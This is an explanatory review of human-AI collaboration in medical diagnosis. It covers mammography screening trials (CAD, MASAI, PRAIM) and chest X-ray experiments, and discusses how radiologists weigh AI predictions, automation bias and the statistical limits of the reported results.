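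Not all the results for computer-aided detection (CAD) were negative. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. The trial addressed whether software can replace a second reader, which is different from whether it makes the first one more accurate and close to what MASAI later tested.

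### Reader and software as one system

One might guess that radiologists simply ignored the marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, found otherwise when they reanalysed a British trial. Fifty experienced readers had each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. On average the software changed neither sensitivity nor specificity. But many individual decisions about the cancers had changed:

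| | Wrong without CAD, right with it | Right without CAD, wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly | 147 | 113 |
| Cancers that CAD missed | 73 | 89 |
| Total | 220 | 202 |

Some of these changes are noise, since a reader will sometimes judge the same image differently the second time. But the software also influenced the changes, because readers more often improved when CAD was right and more often got worse when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out.

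The potential gain was much larger. Without CAD, readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions, and in 314 of those cases the software had marked the right place. If readers had used every correct mark and missed no additional cancers, the miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. In the terms of the first section, the software's additional information could have lowered the miss rate by about ten percentage points, but the penalty for combining it badly cancelled nearly all of that gain.

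In a follow-up experiment, Alberdi and colleagues chose a set of cases in which CAD missed 20 of the 30 cancers. After they removed six cancers that were probably invisible on any mammogram, readers with CAD caught 61% of the rest, while a separate group of similar readers without CAD caught 73%. The set contained far more CAD failures than a clinic would see, so the experiment shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

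The explanation seems to be that readers took an unmarked mammogram as a sign that the woman was healthy, although they had been instructed to treat the marks only as a prompt to look. The software marked most mammograms, so the absence of marks was fairly good evidence of health. Relying on it was reasonable for most women but dangerous for those whose cancers the software had difficulty detecting. Observers also heard a reader say of a marked case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", which means the marks were affecting the diagnosis as well as the search.

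The harm is greatest when person and machine fail on the same cases. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, borrowed a result from the engineering of backup systems:

P(both overlook a cancer) = P(software overlooks it) × P(reader overlooks it) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the reader and the software tend to miss the same cancers. Suppose each misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are independent, 4% of cancers are missed by both. If both detect every cancer in the easier half and each independently misses 40% of the harder half, 8% are missed by both, although each still misses 20% overall. In the British trial, the errors of readers and software were strongly correlated, even when the readers had not seen the software's marks.

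This formula assumes that the reader searches the image without being influenced by the software. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers work that way, so they also built a model in which the reader's chance of missing a cancer depends on whether the software marked it. They calculate this separately for easy and difficult cancers, with numbers that are illustrative but of a realistic size:

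| | Share of cancers | Software misses | Reader misses if software misses | Reader misses if software marks | Reader misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 14.3% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 60.5% |

For easy cancers, the last column is 0.07 × 18% + 0.93 × 14% = 14.3%. Weighting the two rows by their shares gives an overall miss rate of 18.9%.

Now suppose that a developer can cut the software's misses tenfold, but only for one kind of cancer. The same numbers give these results:

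| | Software alone misses | Reader with software misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Ten times fewer misses on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Ten times fewer misses on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% |

A test of the software alone would favour the improvement on easy cancers, but that improvement hardly helps, because readers detect those cancers almost as well without a mark. Even with perfect software, readers would still miss 16.6% of cancers, because they sometimes dismiss a correct mark. The model assumes that readers behave the same way after the software improves, which is plausible only for small changes.

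### The threshold for an alarm

A designer must also set the threshold for how suspicious a spot has to be before the software marks it. CAD's designers accepted many false marks, about two per case in one study, in order to mark up to 90% of cancers. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, examined the same choice for factories, aircraft and power plants, where an automatic alarm alerts a person who then checks the situation. They treated the alarm and the person as two detectors that receive partly correlated, noisy information. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the alarm and person together, because the number of alarms affects how the person works.

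An example with invented numbers shows why. Of 10,000 women screened, 100 have cancer. A radiologist looks only at the scans the software flags, and looks less carefully when it flags more.

| Setting | Cancers flagged | Healthy women flagged | Flagged cancers the radiologist recognises | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 400 | 95% | 76 |
| Loose | 90 | 2,900 | 80% | 72 |

If ten more cancers are worth 2,500 more false alarms, the loose setting is better for the software alone, but the strict setting is better for the pair. If the radiologist could dismiss false alarms quickly and without tiring, the loose setting would be better for the pair too. A developer therefore can't find the best threshold from the software's test results and has to measure what users do at different settings.

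### The MASAI trial

In MASAI, the AI gives every mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marks suspicious findings for the readers. The system therefore applies two aggregation rules in sequence. A fixed protocol uses the score to set the number of readers, and the readers then decide, using the AI's output as advice.

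Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to this procedure or to standard double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for all but 19 of them. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

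| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Detection was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the reading workload was 44% lower. The workload fell mostly because of the rule. If a tenth of mammograms get two readers and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a reduction of 45%.

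The extra detections are well established, but they aren't always a benefit. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which is called *overdiagnosis*, and treating them does only harm. These cancers still raise the detection rate. The rate also leaves out cancers that the programme missed, which is why the trial's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers.

### Why interval cancers measure the whole programme

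An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. The programme has failed a woman with an interval cancer, whichever part of it was responsible. The AI may have given a low score, so that only one radiologist examined the images. The radiologist may have overlooked the tumour, or noticed the AI's mark and dismissed it. In a consensus discussion, colleagues may have persuaded a radiologist who suspected cancer not to recall the woman. A test of the AI alone would detect only the first of these failures.

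The measure also reduces the problem of selective labels. Doctors examine recalled women further, so they soon learn whether a recall was right. Women whom the programme clears are not examined further, but most cancers that matter in the short term will become apparent within two years.

Some interval cancers grow so quickly that no reader could have seen them at screening, so the rate can't fall to zero. The rate is also an intermediate measure, because the purpose of screening is to prevent deaths. And interval cancers are so rare that the difference between groups in MASAI, about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, could easily be due to chance.

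### The claim of a 12% reduction

When the final results came out, Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported that screening with AI had reduced interval cancers by 12%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also stated that it reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The figure comes from the ratio of the two rates, 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88.

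The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. The best single estimate is a 12% reduction, but the trial did not establish any reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper that strongly favours AI in screening, also describes the reduction as non-significant.

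The trial tested a weaker claim, called *non-inferiority*. The researchers decided in advance that the AI procedure would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The upper limit was 18%, so it passed narrowly. A 20% increase would have meant about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Accepting that risk in return for 44% less reading is a value judgement, and a programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably choose a stricter margin.

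If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about eleven times as many women, or well over a million, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Claims about aggressive cancers are based on even fewer cases. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description, and the largest gap they list is 43 against 59, for interval cancers outside the least aggressive subtype, luminal A. By a rough calculation, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 1 time in 9 if there were no real difference.

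The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs care too. Sensitivity here is the number of detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

with AI, if interval cancers had not fallen: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%

Double reading had a sensitivity of about 74%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain would have appeared even if interval cancers had not fallen. Overdiagnosis would also raise sensitivity without reducing interval cancers.

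Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Yet, counting interval cancers, doctors found about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the double-reading group. Apart from chance, the extra cancers must be either ones that double reading would have found at a later round or ones that would never have caused harm. The European panel notes that most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. This is encouraging, but the next screening round will be a better test. If the AI group then has correspondingly fewer cancers, AI-supported screening found the extra ones earlier.

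### What the trial can't tell about the parts

MASAI changed several things at once. The AI selected which mammograms got a second reader, most mammograms went from two readers to one, and the remaining readers saw the AI's marks. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes, which a health service needs to know before adopting all of them, but which is less helpful to a service that wants only some.

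Under the MASAI rule, no mammogram gets more readers than under double reading, and about nine in ten get fewer, so the additional detections must come from people reading differently rather than from extra readings. They may read differently because they see the marks, know that a score of 10 means a higher risk, or have more time. The trial can't separate these explanations or show how readers weighed the marks against their own impressions, a question that experiments on chest X-rays examine directly.

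*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of how many cancers might be missed without the second reader. Researchers ran an AI on old mammograms from women with 949 cancers detected by double reading and 305 interval cancers. The AI gave a score of 10 to 92.7% of the detected cancers. The other 69 would have had only one reader under the MASAI rule. For 21 of the 69, just one of the two radiologists had been suspicious, so a single reader would have missed perhaps half of those 21, or about 1% of the 949. The AI also gave a score of 10 to 122 of the interval cancers. Two radiologists had already cleared each of these, so a second reading was evidently not enough, but an AI mark in the right place might have changed the decision for some.

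*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also summarises studies of other arrangements. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI gave a detection rate 4% higher than double reading, and using AI alone gave a rate 2% lower. Both passed a test of non-inferiority. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, with no significant change in recalls. The AI did not replace a second reader there, so the Korean result is closer to an estimate of what the AI's advice adds. The review calculates a pooled result for the three studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

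A trial could separate the effects of a second reader and of the AI's marks in one population by comparing four groups: one or two readers, each with and without the marks. It would need to be very large to compare interval cancers, but detection and recall rates would give useful results sooner. It might also show whether 10 is the right score at which to add a reader. MASAI tested only one cut-off, and Sorkin and Woods's result implies that the AI's stand-alone accuracy isn't enough to choose the right one.

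The software also changes after the trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of a commercial system, Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model on past mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The software therefore got better mainly at recognising cancers that readers already found, which is close to the improvement on easy cancers in the model from 2003. Under the MASAI rule, this could still help a little by sending more of those cancers to two readers. The study also notes that several models now have almost identical accuracy on Norwegian data, and suggests that the remaining challenge may be how to combine them with radiologists.

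### Germany's PRAIM study, where readers chose when to use the AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI in routine screening, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Every mammogram still had two readers, but each of the 119 radiologists could decide for each examination whether to use the AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its readers used it. Employees of Vara, which makes the software, co-wrote the paper.

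The AI labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It also provided a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area and a prompt to take a second look.

This design is more careful than the old CAD. Alerts are rare and appear only after the radiologist has reached a judgement, so they can't influence the first reading. But the "normal" label is visible from the start, and it makes explicit the reassurance that radiologists used to take from an unmarked image. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with no label. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may exploit people's tendency to trust automation, and regard this as a possible way to reduce unnecessary recalls.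 If the label also leads radiologists to miss a cancer, the harm will show up only in the interval cancers.

Letting radiologists choose which software to use caused a serious problem for the evaluation. Some used the AI software to read the examinations it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study and because consensus meetings were easier when everyone had used the same program. This switching put more of the women who were likely to have cancer in the comparison group.

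The researchers had to change their analysis plan. For each examination they estimated how likely it was that the AI software would be used, given the radiologists involved and whether the AI had labelled the images normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way. The adjustment changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
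|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | about +8% |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | about +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) |

*Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.*

The increase in cancers detected appears with or without the adjustment, but more than half of its size comes from the adjustment. The finding that recalls did not rise depends entirely on the adjustment. The researchers checked their method in several ways, including a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect and showed almost none (0.8%). These checks make the adjustment credible, but a randomised trial like MASAI doesn't need one.

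PRAIM shows more about what the AI and the readers each contributed, because its software logged how readers responded to the AI's advice. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software showed 2,233 safety-net alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may be slightly too strong, since the other reader could have flagged some of them. Readers also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had labelled normal and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer. So readers did correct errors by the AI, but with many false alarms. In a hypothetical calculation that accepted every "normal" label without a human reading, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower.

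The benefit of the extra detections is less clear than in MASAI. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was DCIS, and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have interval cancer rates, which need two to three years of follow-up, but they still call for urgent efforts to bring AI into screening guidelines. Gommers and colleagues, who had interval cancer rates, conclude more cautiously that programmes may consider adopting AI.

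Denmark has already brought AI into its national programme. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. These figures compare periods before and after the change, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed, but they moved in the same direction as the trial's results.

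For a programme that already uses double reading, MASAI is good evidence that the AI rule can replace most second readings without a large rise in missed cancers. It is less useful to programmes with a single reader, which have no second reading to replace, and it can't show whether radiologists would lose skill after years of working this way. A programme that adopts the rule should keep counting interval cancers, with separate counts for women whose mammograms were read by one radiologist and by two, and restart the counts after each major software update.

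Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and nobody yet knows how often they were right. PRAIM's follow-up could show this, which MASAI can't. If few of those women develop cancer before their next screening, the rejections mostly spared them unnecessary tests. If many do, the radiologists relied too little on the AI, and the programme would have a reason to send rejected alerts to another reader.

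## Chest X-rays and how radiologists weigh AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how radiologists weigh an AI's output against their own impression of a chest X-ray, something the MASAI trial could not show. This required a more artificial set-up, in which radiologists stated their judgements as numbers, with and without the AI. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and they moved their judgements towards it, but on average they became no more accurate.

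### The experiment

The participants were 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. They judged past cases from a set of 324 patients at Stanford University's health system.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The experimenters varied whether they also saw the AI's prediction and the patient's clinical history, which gave four conditions: X-ray alone, X-ray with AI, X-ray with history, and all three. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 research model called CheXpert, gives a probability for each of several findings from the image alone, so the history is private information that the AI lacks. The history can matter a good deal. A cloudy patch on the lung probably means pneumonia in a patient with a persistent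 cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

For each possible finding, the radiologist set a slider to a probability and, unless the finding was clearly absent, said whether to treat or follow up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and any abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

Most participants saw each patient only once, with 15 patients in each condition. The Vietnamese radiologists read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget the cases. Another 35 radiologists read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

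The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital, who read all 324 cases along with the patients' histories. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%. The experimenters used a panel because many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, which is the selective labels problem again.

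### What each source added

A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI achieved 0.85 on this measure and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have reached 0.88.

The table shows what happened when radiologists received each source. Distances are between probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and the panel's verdict is either 0 or 1.

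| | X-ray alone | Effect of adding the AI | Effect of adding the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Distance from the panel's verdict | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Seconds per patient | 154 | +6 | +8 |

The radiologists clearly used the AI, since their answers moved about 18% closer to its predictions. But their answers got no closer to the panel's verdict. The history brought them 4% closer to that verdict, a small but statistically significant improvement.

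The average effect of showing radiologists the AI's predictions combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Seeing the predictions also tended to help radiologists who had been unsure themselves and to make those who had been confident that nothing was there less accurate.

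Some of that harm could come from measuring accuracy as the distance between the reported probability and the truth. Suppose that 25 of 100 similar patients have an opacity. A radiologist who reports 0% for all of them has an average distance of 0.25, while one who reports the correct 25% has an average distance of 0.375. A radiologist can therefore score worse after replacing false certainty with a more accurate probability. However, the radiologists' treatment decisions also got worse when the AI was unsure, and the assessment of those decisions doesn't have this flaw.

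The evidence that the history helps is weaker than the evidence that the AI does not. The benefit of the history nearly disappears if the experimenters first correct for each radiologist's tendency to state probabilities too high or too low. It disappears entirely if radiologists are judged against the average view of other participants who had not seen the history, which is unsurprising because radiologists then get no credit for using it. Across the alternative standards, the AI's average effect ranges from a 3% improvement to a 9% deterioration.

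### Comparing radiologists with an ideal Bayesian

An ideal Bayesian combines evidence by the rules of probability and knows how reliable each piece is. Someone like this can always ignore the AI's prediction, so seeing it can't make their decisions worse on average. The radiologists did make worse decisions when shown some predictions, so they must have been making some mistake.

To assess how radiologists weighed the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what an ideal Bayesian would have concluded from the same evidence. They could not see what a radiologist noticed in an image, but they had the probabilities the same radiologist gave for that patient without the AI. They trained a statistical model on thousands of readings to predict the panel's verdict from those probabilities and the AI's. They then used the model's predictions as a benchmark for what the radiologist concluded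 after seeing the AI's prediction.

They then described the radiologists' behaviour with two weights:

final odds = (own odds)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal Bayesian radiologist sets both weights to 1 and judges this strength given what he or she has already seen.

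The first error, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*, is to give the AI too little weight relative to one's own judgement, so that *b* is smaller than *d*. They estimate *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. The second error, *signal dependence neglect*, is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen, although both come from the same X-ray. It is a broader form of the correlation neglect described in the first section. Of the three models Agarwal and colleagues compared, the one that included both errors fitted the radiologists' answers best.

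### How each error changes a decision

Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' treatment choices that the typical participant regarded a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. Such a radiologist should follow up when the probability of a finding exceeds about 33% (odds of 1 to 2). The examples below apply this threshold to invented patients.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Even after allowing for what the radiologist has seen, the AI's confident prediction that there is one should multiply the odds by 8. The correct odds are then 8 to 9, or a 47% chance, so the patient needs a follow-up. But if the radiologist gives full weight to their own judgement and only the estimated weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence, that evidence multiplies the odds by only 8^0.26, or 1.7. The radiologist then puts the chance at 16% and does not order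 a follow-up.

This error wastes the AI's help, but the patient is no worse off, because the radiologist would also have done nothing without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in general, someone who gives their own evidence full weight and only underweights the AI never makes a worse decision with the AI than without it.

Ignoring the overlap is more dangerous, because it can move a judgement in the wrong direction. Suppose a second radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of an opacity at 30%, just below the threshold. The AI reports 35%. Taken alone, that score triples the odds of an opacity, because only about 15% of patients have one. But suppose X-rays with a shadow like this usually get a much higher score. A radiologist who has already seen the shadow should then find 35% mildly reassuring, and multiply the odds by perhaps 0.7.

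| | Probability of an opacity | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without the AI | 30% | no follow-up |
| Ideal Bayesian with the AI | 23% | no follow-up |
| Radiologist who ignores the overlap | 57% | follow-up |
| Radiologist who makes both errors | 39% | follow-up |

In the last row, which uses both estimated weights, the two errors partly cancel, but the patient still gets an unnecessary follow-up that would not have happened without the AI's prediction. In the real data, radiologists who saw an AI prediction between 20% and 60% also raised their probabilities on average, whereas the ideal Bayesian would have lowered them.

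In about 23% of readings, ignoring the overlap pointed in the wrong direction, and the AI made those readings worse, as the theory predicts. Across all readings, the ideal Bayesian would have reduced the distance from the panel's verdict by roughly a third. This figure overstates the possible gain from using the AI better, because the benchmark also corrects how radiologists state probabilities.

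The same issue weakens the case for the first error. After correcting the radiologists' unaided probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues estimate *b* at 0.60 and *d* at 0.64, which is nearly equal weight. The apparent distrust of the AI may therefore largely reflect how people use a slider. The second error remains after the correction. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, so it deserves a little more caution than the effects in the first table.

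### Why each case should go to the person or the AI

An ideal Bayesian radiologist should see the AI's prediction for every case. For actual radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues compare three options: the AI decides alone, the radiologist decides alone, or the radiologist decides after seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's answer, but the AI alone does better still, and seeing the prediction doesn't save the radiologist time. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better without seeing its prediction. Combining the two is therefore the best option in few cases. Amin and colleagues reached similar advice from theory for sources of information that overlap heavily.

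The best way to divide cases between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding, compared with about $10 for a radiologist's reading. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually working without the AI. This division would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read every case unaided, and would save about $4.90 per patient.

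The calculated saving may be hard to achieve in practice. The analysis treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist who must still check the same X-ray for fractures saves little time when the AI has ruled out an opacity. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their approach suits cases where the treating doctor has one question. They also assume that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did in the experiment, but a radiologist who knows that the AI has handled the easy cases might become more suspicious of the rest.

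### A follow-up that tested the design

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, examine that last problem with a task that is easier to study. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had no web access.

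In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and the researchers measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's stated probability. When the AI said 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 50% of the time. But when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The researchers could use this curve to predict the accuracy of many designs without testing each one.

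| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's prediction | 67.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| People, seeing the AI's prediction | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 75.1% |

In a second stage, they tested five designs on new participants, including all of these except leaving everything to the AI. Every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the predicted value. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the others added almost nothing, which supports the advice from the X-ray experiment.

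When people had to make every decision, they gained about six percentage points from seeing the AI's prediction, whereas the radiologists gained nothing on average. This is probably because the people's information overlapped less with the AI's. They could look things up that the language model could not, and their unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with its predictions. In a hospital that must keep a radiologist in every decision, AI advice could therefore help much more than the X-ray experiment suggests if it is based on evidence the radiologist lacks.

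The prediction method may not transfer well to radiology. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown, which is least likely to hold when the person and the AI study the same image.

The follow-up also suggests a different reason why people underuse the AI. Participants gave its predictions roughly the weight they deserved but were too sure of their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. If that is the cause, showing people evidence of the AI's accuracy won't help much, and they will need to see their own error rates.

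The best division of work also changes as the AI improves. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The 51% share for radiologists applies to a model from 2019, so a hospital with newer software would have to calculate its own share.

### The rational agent as a general method

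The method used in the X-ray analysis applies to any decision with a measurable payoff. Hullman, Kale and Hartline compare people with a rational agent who has the same information, as do Guo and co-authors. The comparison distinguishes poor decisions made because information was missing from those made because the person did not use available information.

The evaluator first specifies what the person must decide, what can be true and how bad each kind of error is. The evaluator then calculates how well a rational agent would do with the person's information alone, and how well with the AI's prediction added. The difference is the *value of information* in the AI's prediction for someone who already has the other information. Finally, the evaluator measures how well real people do with both.

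Here are two invented hospitals in which the AI appears to be equally useless:

| Correct decisions per 100 | Hospital E | Hospital F |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without the AI | 86 | 86 |
| Radiologists with the AI | 86 | 86 |
| Rational agent with the radiologists' information | 88 | 88 |
| Rational agent with the AI's prediction as well | 94 | 89 |

At Hospital E, perfect use of the AI would add six correct decisions per 100, but the radiologists are getting none of them. Training or a different aggregation rule could recover some. At Hospital F, even perfect use would add only one per 100. Training radiologists to use the AI would not be worth the time there, and the hospital would do better to look for a source of new information. A trial comparing radiologists with and without the AI would give the same result at both hospitals.

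The method is fair only if people had the information the rational agent needed. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they received figures on its accuracy and 50 example images with its predictions. The statistical benchmark was fitted to thousands of readings labeled with the panel's verdicts. Radiologists can't learn from 50 examples how often the AI's errors coincide with their own, so part of the loss may come from missing information about the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. An experimenter could find out by showing each radiologist many of their past disagreements with the AI and who was right in each case.

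### Physicians who kept to a wrong classification

Feedback doesn't always correct a mistaken belief, though. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians a false AI classification and enough evidence to discover the error.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to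 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug.

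The second experiment shows a clearer departure from rational judgment than the first. In the first, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance would produce a gap of 14 points or more in recovery rates about a third of the time, so a physician who began by trusting the label had no strong reason to stop. In the second, physicians saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients. The two groups recovered at the same rate, yet physicians still rated the drug as moderately effective. For the "highly sensitive" group, the average rating was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have judged the drug without comparing treated and untreated patients.

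It is unclear how much of this has to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues did not include a group that saw no labels or one that saw labels from a human expert. They had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public with a classification they did not attribute to an AI, so any official-looking label might have the same effect. Physicians' stated attitudes to AI did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug.

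These physicians trusted an AI too much, while the radiologists seem to have given theirs too little weight. The radiologists had an image to judge for themselves, but the physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be sensible in that position. Their result is most relevant to a clinician who uses a score for an unfamiliar condition, and less so to a specialist reading an X-ray.

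### How far to trust simulated reading

The biggest doubt about the X-ray experiment concerns the panel. The AI outperforms 78% of radiologists when judged against the panel, but only 43% when judged against the average view of the other participants who had the patient's history. The two standards agree on 89% of verdicts, so the drop comes from the remaining 11%. This matters because discounting an AI of average ability is more reasonable than discounting one that outperforms three-quarters of radiologists. The finding that ignoring overlap does harm depends less on the panel, since confident predictions help and uncertain ones hurt under several standards.

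Two findings suggest that the radiologists did not try less hard because no patient was waiting. They agreed with the panel about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays in clinical practice, and offering some of them the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the experiment was less realistic in other ways, since participants moved sliders where they would normally write a report, had no earlier X-rays to compare, and made treatment decisions that usually belong to another doctor.

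They also had little time to get used to the AI. In routine practice, familiarity seems to change behaviour a great deal. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

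That could mean that they learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped checking. Rates of agreement can't distinguish the two. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to show which explanation is correct. Radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others accepting nearly all of them. An average weight like the 0.26 from the X-ray experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how any one radiologist uses the AI, especially after a year or two of working with it.

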